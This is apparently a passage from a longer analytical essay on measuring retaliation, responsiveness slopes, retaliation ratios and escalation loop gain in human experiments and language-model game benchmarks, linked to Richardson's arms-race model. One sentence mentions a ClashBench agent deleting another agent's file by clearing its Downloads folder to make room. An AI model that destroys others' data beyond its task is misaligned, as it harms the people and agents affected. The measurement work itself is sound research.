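The average reply combines the chance that an agent retaliates with the size of the retaliation when it does. Suppose one agent always sends back half of what it received, and another tosses a coin and sends back either the full amount or nothing. Both have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5. But if two copies of the first agent start from 8 points, they send 4, then 2, then 1, while two copies of the second keep sending 8 until a coin toss leads one of them to send nothing. The chance and size of retaliation are therefore worth reporting separately for each level of provocation.

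Nikiforakis ran an experiment with a single added stage in which punished players could punish back. When he reshuffled the groups every period, players answered a quarter of 136 punishments. Of those replies, 55% used as many points as the player had received and 13% used more. When the groups stayed together, players answered 30% of 91 punishments, and 44% of those replies used equal points while 41% used more. So players let most punishments pass, but when they replied, they usually matched or exceeded the punishment. In the reshuffled groups, this averages roughly a quarter of a point sent per point received, if the size of a punishment did not affect the chance of a reply, although hardly any players responded at that rate.

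### Five rounds of punishment in groups of four

The most detailed evidence on people's responsiveness comes from Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*. They divided 96 biology students into groups of four. Each student either put €1 into a common pot or kept it, and five rounds of punishment followed. In every round, a player could send each of the others between 0 and 10 punishment units, and each unit cost the sender €0.10 and the target €0.30. Everybody saw who had punished whom and by how much. The students played this sequence three times, always in new groups, and nobody told them how many rounds to expect.

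Fehl and colleagues estimated how the number of punishment units a player got back depended on the number that player had sent in the previous round. They used Poisson regression, a method for counts in which each extra unit sent multiplies the expected number returned by a constant factor. The coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.23 depending on the round, so each extra unit raised the expected number returned by 16% (e^0.15 = 1.16) to 26% (e^0.23 = 1.26).

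Converting these factors to slopes requires the intercepts, which ran from −1.03 to −0.61. With a mid-range intercept of −0.8 and coefficient of 0.2, the expected reply is e^(−0.8 + 0.2) = 0.55 units after a provocation of 1 unit, 1.2 after 5 units and 3.3 after 10. The slope therefore rises from 0.12 between the first and second units to 0.60 between the ninth and tenth. It averages about 0.3 over the whole range, similar to the rough figure from Nikiforakis's players.

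A second model in the same study gives larger coefficients, between 0.42 and 0.48 in rounds 2 to 4 and 0.20 in round 5. The first model covers only players who had received at least 1 unit of punishment. The second also includes the many cases in which a player had received none from the other person, and it controls for both players' contributions. Part of the difference in coefficients probably comes from the change in retaliation between receiving no punishment and receiving some, which the first model can't estimate.

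The second model also shows what an intercept can include. Nobody had received any units before the first punishment round, so every punishment in that round would count towards *a*. A contributor facing a free rider sent about 13 times as many units (e^2.55) as a contributor facing another contributor. Most early punishment was therefore a response to free riding. But 26 of the 174 first-round punishments went from a free rider to a contributor. Pre-emptive retaliation is a less convincing explanation for these, because the free rider could have waited and retaliated later.

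#### Revenge that waits

The share of punishing players who retaliated fell from 80% in the first sequence to 58% in the second and 42% in the third, but some players had not become more forgiving. After the first sequence, players could guess that the fifth punishment round would be the last. In each of the next two sequences, ten of the 96 players spent heavily on punishment in that round, about 9 units each. In the second sequence, 30% of these late punishments avenged something from round 4 and 40% avenged something from rounds 1 to 3. In the third, the shares were 26% and 47%.

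A regression that looks back only one round gives badly wrong results for players who delay retaliation. Suppose a player receives 5 units in round 1 and none afterwards, then sends 9 units in round 5 and none before. The pairs of units received and units sent in the following round are (5, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 9). Their slope is −0.6 and their intercept is 3, so the player appears to attack without provocation and to attack less after being attacked. The estimates from Fehl and colleagues show traces of this pattern. Of the four rounds in which retaliation was possible, round 5 had the smallest coefficient for provocation and the highest intercept.

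Adding the punishment received two, three and four rounds earlier to the regression would help capture delayed retaliation. With a scripted partner, it is simpler to assign the provocation at random and add up all the punishment the agent sends for the rest of the game. An agent that never knows which round is the last also has less reason to wait before retaliating.

#### Pairs

Fehl and colleagues ran a second experiment with 42 students in pairs. The students played five sequences, each with a prisoner's dilemma followed by five punishment rounds. Only 30% of the students ever punished anyone, compared with 85% in the groups. About 35% of those who were punished retaliated, and this share dropped from 65% in the first sequence to 11% in the last.

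Fehl and colleagues attribute the contrast to the group setting, in which a free rider stands out against several contributors and defecting in return would also hurt those contributors. The punishment options also differed. Group members could send as little as €0.10 worth of punishment, whereas a player in a pair had to spend exactly €0.50 or nothing. People who would have punished mildly in a group may therefore not have punished at all in a pair. Because the amount was fixed, the pair experiment shows how often people retaliated but not how retaliation varied with the size of the punishment received.

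### Who punishes, and with what right

People can respond differently to punishments of the same size. In the groups, when a contributor punished a free rider in the first round, this led to a chain of at least three punishments in 23% of cases. All other first-round punishments led to such a chain in about half of cases. People seem to respond to what they think the punishment is for, and a slope estimated from deserved and undeserved punishments together averages over this difference.

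Motives are hard to infer from punishment points alone. Kamei and Tabero had some participants decide in teams of three and studied what team members said to each other before they punished or retaliated. The reasoning that language models write out is a similar record, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

Power also affects retaliation, in a direction that surprised the experimenters. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had 120 people play a 50-round prisoner's dilemma in which either player could pay 1 unit to punish the other after each round. A weak player's punishment took 1 unit from the target and a strong player's took 4. Bone and colleagues expected strong players to punish weak ones with little fear of retaliation. They counted a retaliation when a player defected, was punished,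 and in the next round punished a partner who had cooperated. This definition excludes punishments that might only have been a response to a new defection.

| | Punished by a weak partner (loses 1) | Punished by a strong partner (loses 4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak player** | 0% retaliated | 21% retaliated |
| **Strong player** | 0% retaliated | 24% retaliated |

Nobody retaliated against a weak partner, and weak and strong players were about equally likely to retaliate against a strong one. Retaliation seems to have depended on the harm received rather than the player's own strength. Bone and colleagues suggest that punishment from a strong player looks like an attempt to get ahead, since it reduces the target's payoff far more than the punisher's. The table covers only 107 opportunities to retaliate. If these were spread evenly, each cell would hold about 27, and a cell with a true retaliation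 rate of 10% would still show no retaliation about one time in 17.

The experiment also shows that when agents differ in power, measured responsiveness depends on the units used. A weak player who retaliates against a strong one does 1 unit of harm in return for 4, while a strong player does 4 in return for 4, though both made the same choice and spent the same amount. The slope for units of harm therefore differs from the slope for units spent, and researchers should say which one they are reporting.

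Counting punishments alone would also have missed much of the reaction to punishment. When two strong players met and one defected against a cooperating partner, the defector cooperated in the next round 71% of the time if the partner did not punish and 22% of the time if the partner did. Players of both types were also more likely to sit out the next round after a punishment.

### The drop in cooperation after exploitation

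Most experiments on language models use the prisoner's dilemma without punishment points, where a partner either defects or doesn't. The nearest equivalent of the slope is then a difference between two probabilities. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, a set of tests for social behaviour in language models, call it the conditional cooperation drop:

drop = P(cooperate after CC) − P(cooperate after CD).

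The drop in cooperation is the agent's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after the partner exploited it. If we code cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, and regress the agent's next move on the partner's last move using only rounds in which the agent had cooperated, the slope *b* is the drop. The intercept is the agent's chance of defecting after mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat and grim both have a drop of 1, and generous tit-for-tat has a drop of 2/3.

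Jung and colleagues tested five small open-weight models, three of them reasoning models and two instruction-tuned models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four opponents. The opponents followed fixed memory-one strategies from an earlier experiment on people. Two were extortionate strategies, which try to take the larger share of any gains, and two were generous strategies, which accept the smaller share.

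| Model | Type | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.28 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models tend towards passive compliance, which leaves them open to exploitation. The table includes only two such models, and Olmo scored below Gemma, so it supports a claim about Llama better than one about the whole class. A drop near 0 is ambiguous, because it can come from an agent that forgives everything or from one that mostly defects whatever happens. Only an extreme value narrowly limits both cooperation rates. Qwen's 0.93 means it cooperated at least 93% of the time after mutual cooperation and at most 7% of the time after exploitation.

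The researchers also tried adding a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the best total over the game. This hardly changed Qwen's responsiveness, with a drop of 0.93 without the reminder and 0.91 with it. The summary table lists drops of 0.49 and 0.91 for reasoning models, but these can't be compared to measure the reminder's effect, because 0.49 is the average of three models without the reminder and 0.91 is Qwen's result alone. The reminder did widen the gap between Qwen's cooperation rates with generous and with extortionate opponents, from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because Qwen cooperated more steadily with the generous ones.

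The drop may also reflect differences between opponents rather than a response to the last move. The generous opponents always cooperated after the model had cooperated, so they defected only when the model had defected in the previous round. The extortionate opponents opened with a defection and sometimes defected even after mutual cooperation. Rounds after CC and rounds after CD therefore come largely from different opponents. A model that ignored the last move could still show a large drop if it cooperated 90% of the time with generous opponents and 10% of the time with extortionate ones. If 90% of its CC rounds came from generous games and 90% of its CD rounds from extortionate games, its cooperation rates after the two outcomes would be 0.82 and 0.18, a drop of 0.64. Calculating the drop separately for each opponent would remove most of this effect.

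The drop also covers only the next round, although retaliation in a prisoner's dilemma becomes more severe by lasting longer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) includes a fixed opponent called gradual, which punishes with longer and longer runs of defection. Its first reply looks the same as tit-for-tat's, but the number of defections over the following ten rounds would distinguish the two.

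*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) also isolates the response, using positions from Ludo, a board game in which players race their pieces and can capture a rival's piece, sending it back to the start. Six models saw 40 of the positions twice, once with a neutral history and once with a history of conflict between the players. The share of neutral positions in which a model captures the rival's piece is the intercept, and the increase under the hostile history is the response. Jain and Kumar found measurable shifts and call them a weakness, because the board was the same. Whether such a shift is a weakness depends on whether the rival is likely to attack again.

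### Steps, caps and prices

A straight line poorly describes an agent that retaliates fully once a provocation passes some threshold. For example, an agent might send no points after receiving none, and 3 points after any provocation from 1 to 6. A line fitted to all seven sizes has a slope of 0.32 and an intercept of 1.6, which wrongly implies that the agent punishes unprovoked. Testing only 0 and 1 would give a slope of 3, while testing only 1 to 6 would give a slope of 0.

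Language models may well respond to small provocations about as often as to larger ones. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), four models and more than a thousand people watched a player divide 30 points with somebody else. Each observer could give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more often as the division became more unequal, while the models' punishment rate jumped between an equal split and a split of 16 to 14, then stayed high and fairly flat up to 20 to 10. The observers had lost nothing themselves, so this is not retaliation, and the models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two from DeepSeek) are old. The result is still a good reason to include very small provocations in a test and to plot the replies before fitting a line.

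The slope may also differ between harm and concessions, in which case a single line fitted to both would describe neither accurately. In Yao and colleagues' production game, the agent's response to the injected betrayal has a slope of 1.25 / 1.875 = 0.67. Its response to the apology has a slope of 0, because the agent only returned to the cooperative level.

A cap on punishment flattens the fitted line at the high end. Suppose an agent would like to send 1.5 points for each point it receives, but the rules allow at most 10. After receiving 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, it sends 3, 6, 9, 10 and 10, and the fitted slope is 0.9. The agent then seems to add less than one point for each extra point it receives, which matters when experimenters multiply two agents' slopes to see whether an exchange between them grows. The experimenter can keep provocations small enough for the agent to stay below the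 cap, or use a regression that treats a reply of 10 as "10 or more". Nikiforakis's rules also capped the harm, since each point took a percentage of the target's earnings and points beyond the tenth had no further effect.

Rising prices can also flatten the slope. In Nikiforakis's experiment, 4 points cost the sender 6 tokens, 8 points cost 20 and 10 points cost 30, so replying in proportion to a harsh punishment cost more per point than replying to a mild one. The price was also based on points from both stages combined. A contributor who had already sent 2 points to a free rider paid 4 tokens for the next 2, while someone who had punished nobody paid 2. A player who had punished in the first stage would therefore show a flatter slope than an equally retaliatory player who had not.

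People generally punish less when it costs more. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the models reacted less to cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. Keeping the cost per point constant prevents changes in cost from distorting the measurement, and repeating the test at two or three costs would show how much an agent holds back because punishing is expensive. Liu and colleagues also found that asking models to rate their emotions made them punish more, so experiments measuring responsiveness should leave such questions out.

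### Retaliation as a deterrent

The main objection to treating high responsiveness as a danger is that it also makes attacking an agent unprofitable. For this reason, Jung and colleagues interpret a low drop as a fault. Fehl and colleagues mention macaques that take revenge on an aggressor's relatives, which apparently makes further attacks less likely. An agent that never responds may keep the peace with cooperative partners but lose everything to partners that exploit it.

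In the prisoner's dilemma we can work out how much responsiveness deterrence takes. Suppose two agents are cooperating, and one considers defecting once and then going back to cooperation. If it behaves, it earns 3 + 3 = 6 over the next two rounds. If it defects, it earns 5 in the first round. In the second it earns 0 if the partner retaliates, which happens with probability *r*, and 3 otherwise. Provided that the partner cooperates again afterwards, the defection pays only if

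5 + 3(1 − *r*) > 6,

that is, if *r* is below 2/3. Generous tit-for-tat, which lets one defection in three pass, sits exactly at this limit. Retaliating every time makes the defection a clear loss, but it also means that every accidental defection draws a reply. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and on the other agent expecting retaliation in the first place.

Deterrence can work with a moderate slope (*b*) and doesn't require a positive intercept (*a*). An agent with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.7 doesn't punish a peaceful partner. An agent with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 deters no one, since its partner receives 2 points however it behaves. Neither number measures the size of individual replies. Two agents may both retaliate against two thirds of provocations, one with a single point and the other with ten, and the ten-point replies do far more damage when the provocation was a mistake.

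Responsiveness to punishment also has a drawback, even against a known aggressor. When Qwen3-8B and the other reasoning models met extortionate opponents, they avoided exploitation, but their games tended to settle near mutual defection, where both sides earn only about 1 per round.

The threat of retaliation can also deter players from punishing free riders, as it did in Nikiforakis's experiment. His players punished less often than players in an earlier experiment without a retaliation stage, even though there was more free riding to punish. In groups that stayed together, contributions averaged 8.4 tokens, compared with 14.8 in his control session, where nobody could retaliate. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), attributes the collapse of cooperation to contributors' reluctance to punish free riders. An experimenter can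 detect retaliation that protects free riding by estimating two slopes for each agent, one for punishment received after it has cooperated and one for punishment received after it has taken advantage of others. A steep second slope means the agent retaliates against partners who are trying to stop it from exploiting them.

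## How large retaliation is compared with the provocation

The *retaliation ratio* is the harm an agent does in a retaliation divided by the harm of the provocation. A ratio of 1 means that the agent did as much harm as it received, and a ratio above 1 is escalation. An agent that always retaliates with 5 points has a responsiveness slope of 0, but its retaliation ratio is 2.5 after a provocation of 2 points, 1 after 5 points and 0.5 after 10.

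If an agent's replies follow a line with intercept *a* and slope *b*, its ratio after a provocation of *x* points is

(*a* + *bx*) / *x* = *b* + *a* / *x*.

The ratio equals the slope only when the intercept is 0. With a positive intercept, the ratio is highest after small provocations and falls towards *b* as they get larger. An agent with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, for example, has a ratio of 1.5 after a provocation of 1 point and 0.6 after one of 10. It would seem to escalate in an experiment that used only mild provocations, but not in one that used only severe ones. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the provocation.

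### Averaging several replies

In the exchange between A and B, B answered 2 points with 4, 4 points with 6, and 3 points with 1. Its ratios are 2, 1.5 and 0.33, with a mean of 1.28. In total, B sent 11 points in reply to 9, so its ratio of totals is 11 / 9 = 1.22. The mean counts every reply equally, while the ratio of totals gives more weight to replies to large provocations. The two measures are close for B, but they can support opposite conclusions. An agent that answers 1 point with 5, and 9 points with 3, has a mean ratio of 2.67, which suggests escalation, but a ratio of totals of 0.8, because it does less harm overall than it suffers.

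The mean of several ratios is also biased upwards. An agent whose retaliation is twice the provocation in half of cases and half the provocation in the rest has a mean ratio of 1.25, although doubling and halving cancel out. The geometric mean corrects this by averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting the result back. It is 1 for this agent and also for B, since 2 × 1.5 × 0.33 = 1. The geometric mean suits chains of retaliation because ratios multiply along a chain. The five retaliations between A and B have ratios of 2, 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.33. Their product is 0.5, which equals the last retaliation (1 point) divided by the opening provocation (2 points).

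Logarithms fail when an agent ignores a provocation, because its retaliation is 0 and 0 has no logarithm. Adding 1 to both numbers avoids the problem but distorts small replies. A reply of 2 points to 1 has a ratio of 1.5 after the adjustment, while a reply of 10 points to 5 has a ratio of 1.83, though both are doublings. A better method is to take logarithms only of actual retaliations and report separately how many provocations the agent ignored. Analysts should state whether any average includes ignored provocations. A's mean ratio is 0.5 if the analyst includes the point that A forgave, and 0.75 otherwise.

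The retaliation ratio is undefined when the provocation is 0. An agent that attacks peaceful partners may therefore have a moderate ratio, and only its intercept shows the problem.

### Units and limits

The ratio also depends on what the researcher counts as harm. In the earlier public goods example, a contributor with 24 tokens sends 4 points to a free rider with 44, and the free rider sends 4 points back:

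| Unit | Provocation | Retaliation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points sent | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Tokens destroyed | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Share of the target's tokens | 27% (12 of 44) | 60% (12 of 20) | 2.2 |

Tokens destroyed are the natural default measure of harm. Shares are more informative when an agent needs a minimum amount to keep working, since the same loss may be trivial for a rich agent and ruinous for a poor one. Nikiforakis's percentage-based points create the opposite problem, because if the same two players exchange one point each, they lose equal shares but the ratio in tokens is only about 0.55.

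A cap on punishment limits the possible ratios of retaliation to provocation. If the maximum is 10 points, an agent can answer 1 point with up to ten times the harm, 5 points with at most double, and 10 points with at most the same. Ratios will therefore tend to fall as provocations grow, even if the agent tries to double every one. Using whole numbers also restricts the ratios for small provocations, because an agent can't answer 1 point with 1.5. Provocations of 2 or 4 points allow ratios of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

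Kamei and Tabero's experiment with students in York also prevented punishment from pushing a player's earnings for the period below zero, but still charged the sender in full. Ten points sent to a player with 9 tokens left therefore destroyed 9 tokens instead of 30, so multiplying points by 3 would overstate the harm here.

### When an exchange grows

Suppose that A's replies have intercept *a*₁ and slope *b*₁, and B's have intercept *a*₂ and slope *b*₂. If A has just sent *x* points, B replies with *a*₂ + *b*₂*x*. A then replies to that, and so its next punishment is

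*a*₁ + *b*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂*x*.

Only the last term depends on *x*. If A had started with one more point, its next punishment would be larger by *b*₁ × *b*₂ points, the one after that by (*b*₁ × *b*₂)², and so on. The product *b*₁ × *b*₂ is the *loop gain*. An initial difference grows with every cycle if the loop gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Whether an exchange grows or dies out depends on the product of the two agents' slopes (the loop gain), so one agent's slope isn't enough to predict the outcome. With intercepts of 0, slopes of 1.5 and 0.5 give a loop gain of 0.75, and the exchange dies out even though the first agent always escalates. If the second agent's slope is 0.8 instead, the loop gain is 1.2 and the exchange grows, although that agent still always returns less than it receives.

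When the loop gain is below 1, the exchange settles at a fixed point, where each agent's punishment exactly reproduces the other's:

A sends (*a*₁ + *b*₁*a*₂) / (1 − *b*₁*b*₂), and B sends (*a*₂ + *b*₂*a*₁) / (1 − *b*₁*b*₂).

Both are 0 if both intercepts are 0. If either agent punishes unprovoked, and both have positive slopes, the two settle at a positive level of punishment and never stop. For example, two agents with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 have a loop gain of 0.25 and a fixed point of 1.5 / 0.75 = 2 points each. Their punishments approach 2 whether they start from 10 (6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on) or from 0 (1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on).

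These agents have a retaliation ratio of 1 at the fixed point, although their slopes are 0.5. Their ratios exceed 1 for provocations smaller than the fixed point and are less than 1 for larger ones. A ratio close to 1 in free play may therefore mean only that the exchange has settled, which is a good reason to measure ratios with provocations chosen by the experimenter.

Even when the loop gain is above 1, a conflict can die out if agents tolerate small provocations. Suppose each agent sends 1.5 times the points it just received, minus 1, and never less than 0. A provocation of 1 point draws a reply of 0.5, and then nothing. A provocation of 3 points draws 3.5, then 4.25, then about 5.4. A provocation of exactly 2 points draws an equal reply, and anything larger escalates until the agents reach a cap or run out of tokens.

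#### The exchange between A and B

The slopes calculated earlier were 0.66 for A and 1.17 for B, which gives a loop gain of 0.77. Because the intercepts are small, the fixed point is within a tenth of a point of zero for both agents. The exchange should therefore fade, as it did, even though B's slope is above 1.

However, the fitted lines describe the path poorly. After A's opening 2 points, they predict a reply of 2.5 from B, then 1.5 from A, and a steady decline from there, but the exchange rose to 6 points before declining. The first three retaliations multiplied the harm by 3 and the last two divided it by 6, so a single loop gain averages growth and decline. The estimate is also very uncertain, since leaving out one reply from each agent could put the product anywhere from −0.75 to 2.

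#### Chance and larger groups

Loop gain is based on averages, so it can mislead when agents retaliate only some of the time. An agent that ignores half of all provocations and answers the rest with triple the harm has a slope of 1.5, so two such agents have a loop gain of 2.25. If nothing caps the harm, the average punishment after ten replies is 58 times its original size (1.5¹⁰). But by then the punishment has dropped to zero in all but one exchange in 1,024, and the average grows because those few exchanges become enormous.

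A group can also be unstable even if each pair in it is stable. Smith (2020) points this out for rivalries between three countries in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. Suppose each agent sends every other agent 0.6 punishment points for each point it received from anyone in the last round. Two such agents calm down, because each round of punishment is 0.6 times the one before. With three agents, each receives punishment from two others, so it sends each of them 1.2 times what each sent it in the last round, and the conflict grows. Tests on pairs could therefore miss escalation that appears once a third agent joins.

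Small differences in retaliation may also determine whether a population keeps cooperating. Wolff (2009), in *Counterpunishment revisited*, modelled a population in which some free riders retaliated against their punishers, and successful and common types spread. Frequent retaliation reduced the number of starting populations from which cooperation survived, while rare retaliation increased it. Wolff suggests that small differences in retaliation, together with the number of retaliation stages, could explain why laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether punishment sustains cooperation.

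### Richardson's arms races

The growth condition comes from the study of war. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, and published them in 1919. In his model, *x* and *y* are the armaments of two nations, and they change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

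*k* and *l* measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms, and *α* and *β* represent the fatigue and expense to each nation of keeping up its own arms. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, positive for a dissatisfied nation and negative for a contented one. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, derives the condition for stability, *αβ* > *kl*.

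This is the same condition as a loop gain below 1. If the first nation has stopped adjusting, d*x*/d*t* is 0 and the first equation becomes

*x* = *g*/*α* + (*k*/*α*) × *y*,

a straight line with intercept *g*/*α* and slope *k*/*α*. The product of the two nations' slopes is *kl*/(*αβ*), which is below 1 exactly when *αβ* is greater than *kl*. The fixed points are the same too.

Richardson concluded that disarmament doesn't last if grievances remain, because two nations with no arms start to build them again at the rates *g* and *h*. Similarly, a feud between agents would return after an operator interrupted it and reset both sides to zero, if the agents' intercepts are positive. Richardson also noticed that two contented nations can still have an arms race if their reactions are strong enough, as happens above the dividing line in the example of agents that tolerate small slights. He suspected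 that defensiveness causes much of what people blame on aggression.

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, with yearly increases of £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. He assumed that the two alliances had equal reactions and equal fatigue, which gave him a single equation for total spending. The increases lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against total spending, with a slope of 0.73 per year. This slope is *k* − *α*, and the race was unstable because it is positive.

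Four points on a line are weak evidence, and adding the two alliances' spending together removed the most important information, which is how each responded to the other. If each alliance had ignored the other and expanded in proportion to its own spending, the total could have followed the same line. Smith describes this as an identification problem, since growth can come from internal pressures or from a common reaction to a third country. Free play in the laboratory creates the same problem.

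Later attempts to estimate the equations have had limited success. According to Smith, most surveys find little evidence of stable reactions between countries' military spending, and the estimates vary with the measure used, such as logarithms or shares of national income. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the fit broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". An agent that looks ahead may reply less harshly as an exchange becomes dangerous, and a slope estimated from its early replies would then overstate the risk.

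### Escalation between people who try to be even

A person can escalate without meaning to. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's finger through a device that measured the force. A motor started each exchange with a weak push of 0.25 newtons. The researchers told each person to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, or 3.2 newtons in total over eight turns. A retaliation ratio of 1.38 on both sides gives a loop gain of 1.9 (1.38 × 1.38), so the force nearly doubled each time both people had taken a turn.

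A second experiment tested the cause. Twelve people felt a push from the motor and reproduced it, either by pressing with their other hand or by moving a joystick that controlled the motor. They used too much force when pressing directly but were much more accurate with the joystick. Compared with the joystick, pressing directly raised the slope between the force felt and the force returned by 49%, and the intercept by 0.53 newtons. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the effects of its own movements and dampens the sensation, so a force people produce themselves feels weaker than an equal force from outside.

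Nobody in these pairs was angry or had anything to avenge, so the experiment shows that errors of perception alone can cause escalation. It doesn't establish that quarrels over money escalate for the same reason, because losing tokens doesn't involve feeling pressure on a finger.

*Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (Keysar et al., 2008) reports five experiments with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. People responded to giving with similar generosity, but they responded more selfishly to taking, even when the result was identical. For example, if one player has 100 points and gives away 50, both end up with 50, just as they do if the other player takes 50, yet people saw the giving as more generous. Further results ruled out the difference between gaining and losing resources as the explanation for this imbalance. Taking also tended to escalate over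 repeated turns.

The escalation may depend on where the players are from. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, repeated the game with 232 pairs of students in the United States and Singapore. In the taking version, one player took as much as they liked from the other's 100 points, and then they swapped roles. Over four rounds, Singaporean pairs took more and more, while American pairs did not. In a second study with eight rounds, taking rose among pairs in Hong Kong, though the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), and again stayed level among Americans. In the giving version, American pairs became more generous in both studies.

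Taking also enriches the taker, so some of the rise may have been greed rather than retaliation. Because both players were free to choose and Deng and colleagues averaged their decisions in each round, the result describes how pairs develop but can't give either player's ratio of retaliation to provocation. Using a scripted partner who always took the same amount would separate a player's response to being robbed from a growing desire to take.

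#### Agents that read exact numbers

A language model that reads "you lost 6 tokens" has no sensation to dampen, so the explanation from the finger experiment doesn't apply to it. An agent could still judge the same loss differently depending on whether it caused or suffered it. It might discount its own punishments as justified, or remember the harm it suffered in more detail than the harm it did. The finding about giving and taking may be more relevant to language models because it depends on what an act means, which a prompt can change without changing the payoffs.

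Exact numbers can also cause escalation if agents confuse units. In York, players learned from the instructions how much others had reduced their earnings, then replied in points that each did 3 tokens of harm. A player who lost 6 tokens and typed "6" to be fair would do 18 tokens of harm, a ratio of 3. If two agents both made this mistake, the loop gain would be 9, and 2 points would lead to 6 and then to the maximum of 10.

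Outside the laboratory, agents may not have numbers for comparing retaliation with provocation. The agent in *ClashBench* that cleared the Downloads folder to make room had no measure of how much it harmed the agent whose file it deleted. Two agents that both try to be proportionate may then disagree about how much harm each has done so far.

A control could separate such errors from deliberate escalation. The experimenter would tell two agents to match the harm they received as exactly as possible, as in the finger experiment, and record their ratios. The same agents would then play without that instruction. If they averaged 1.4 when told to match, a ratio of 1.4 in the ordinary game would not be evidence of vindictiveness. Repeating the control with losses stated in points and in tokens would show how much of the error comes from how the losses are displayed.

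### Counter-punishment that looks twice as large

Average losses can suggest an escalation that did not take place. In the York experiment, the average loss from punishment was 0.98 tokens in the first punishment stage and 2.00 in the counter-punishment stage, a ratio of about 2.

A single point takes 3 tokens from its target, and both averages are below that, so they must include many players who lost nothing. The first average seems to cover nearly everyone, and the second the few who had punished somebody, since only they could receive counter-punishment.

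The regressions for participants who decided in teams of three allow a rough correction. Teams punished nobody in 474 of 536 first-stage decisions and punished in the other 62. The average loss for teams in this stage was 0.81 tokens. If that average covers all 536 decisions, the total loss is about 435 tokens, or about 7 tokens of harm per case of punishment. Teams that had punished then lost an average of 1.69 tokens to counter-punishment. The punished teams would therefore have returned about a quarter of the harm (1.69 / 7 = 0.24), close to the rough figure for Nikiforakis's reshuffled groups.

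Most of the difference comes from the 47 of 69 cases in which a punished team did not retaliate. The 22 teams that did retaliate caused roughly 4.8 tokens of harm each, compared with an average of 6.3 tokens suffered by all punished teams. If the retaliators had suffered about the average, they too returned less than they received. These figures rest on an assumption about the denominators, but they make it very doubtful that counter-punishment was twice as large as the punishment that provoked it.

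Kamei and Tabero examined whether people retaliate less against justified punishers. They classed a punishment as pro-social if its target had contributed less than the group average, and as anti-social otherwise. Pro-social punishers lost 1.87 tokens to counter-punishment and anti-social punishers lost 2.63, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.695). They conclude that justified punishment draws about as much retaliation as unjustified punishment.

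The test used averages for at most 22 groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Anti-social punishers lost more than pro-social ones among individuals (2.93 against 1.93) but less among teams (1.33 against 1.73). The averages also don't account for how severely each kind of punisher had acted, which matters more when comparing the size of retaliation with the provocation. If anti-social punishers had sent only half as many points as pro-social ones, similar losses would mean that people retaliated against them twice as harshly in proportion. These results are therefore compatible with Fehl and colleagues' finding that justified punishments led to fewer chains.

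Two coders read the teams' chat messages to identify motives. Teams that gave an emotional reason for hitting back sent 0.82 more points on average than other punished teams, and Kamei and Tabero infer that emotion drives counter-punishment. But they analysed only the motives on which the coders agreed well enough. Hitting back to prevent future punishment was not among these, so the analysis could not show whether deterrence also mattered.

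### What a retaliation should be proportionate to

The ratios so far compare each retaliation with the last blow. People often judge proportion differently, by looking at the original offence or at all the harm done so far. In the exchange between A and B, the three benchmarks lead to different verdicts:

| Move | Sender | Points | Divided by the last blow | Divided by the original offence | Divided by the balance owed |
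|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 / 2 = 2 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 1 | A was the offender | 4 / 2 = 2 |
| 4 | B | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 / 2 = 3 |
| 5 | A | 3 | 0.5 | A was the offender | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | Nothing owed |

The balance owed is the harm the sender has received so far minus the harm it has already sent. In move 3, A sends 4 points, exactly matching B's last move. But A had already sent 2 points, so the balance owed was only 2, and A's reply is double that. In move 6, B's response looks very restrained compared with the 3 points it has just received, but B had already sent 10 points and received 9, so its balance owed was negative.

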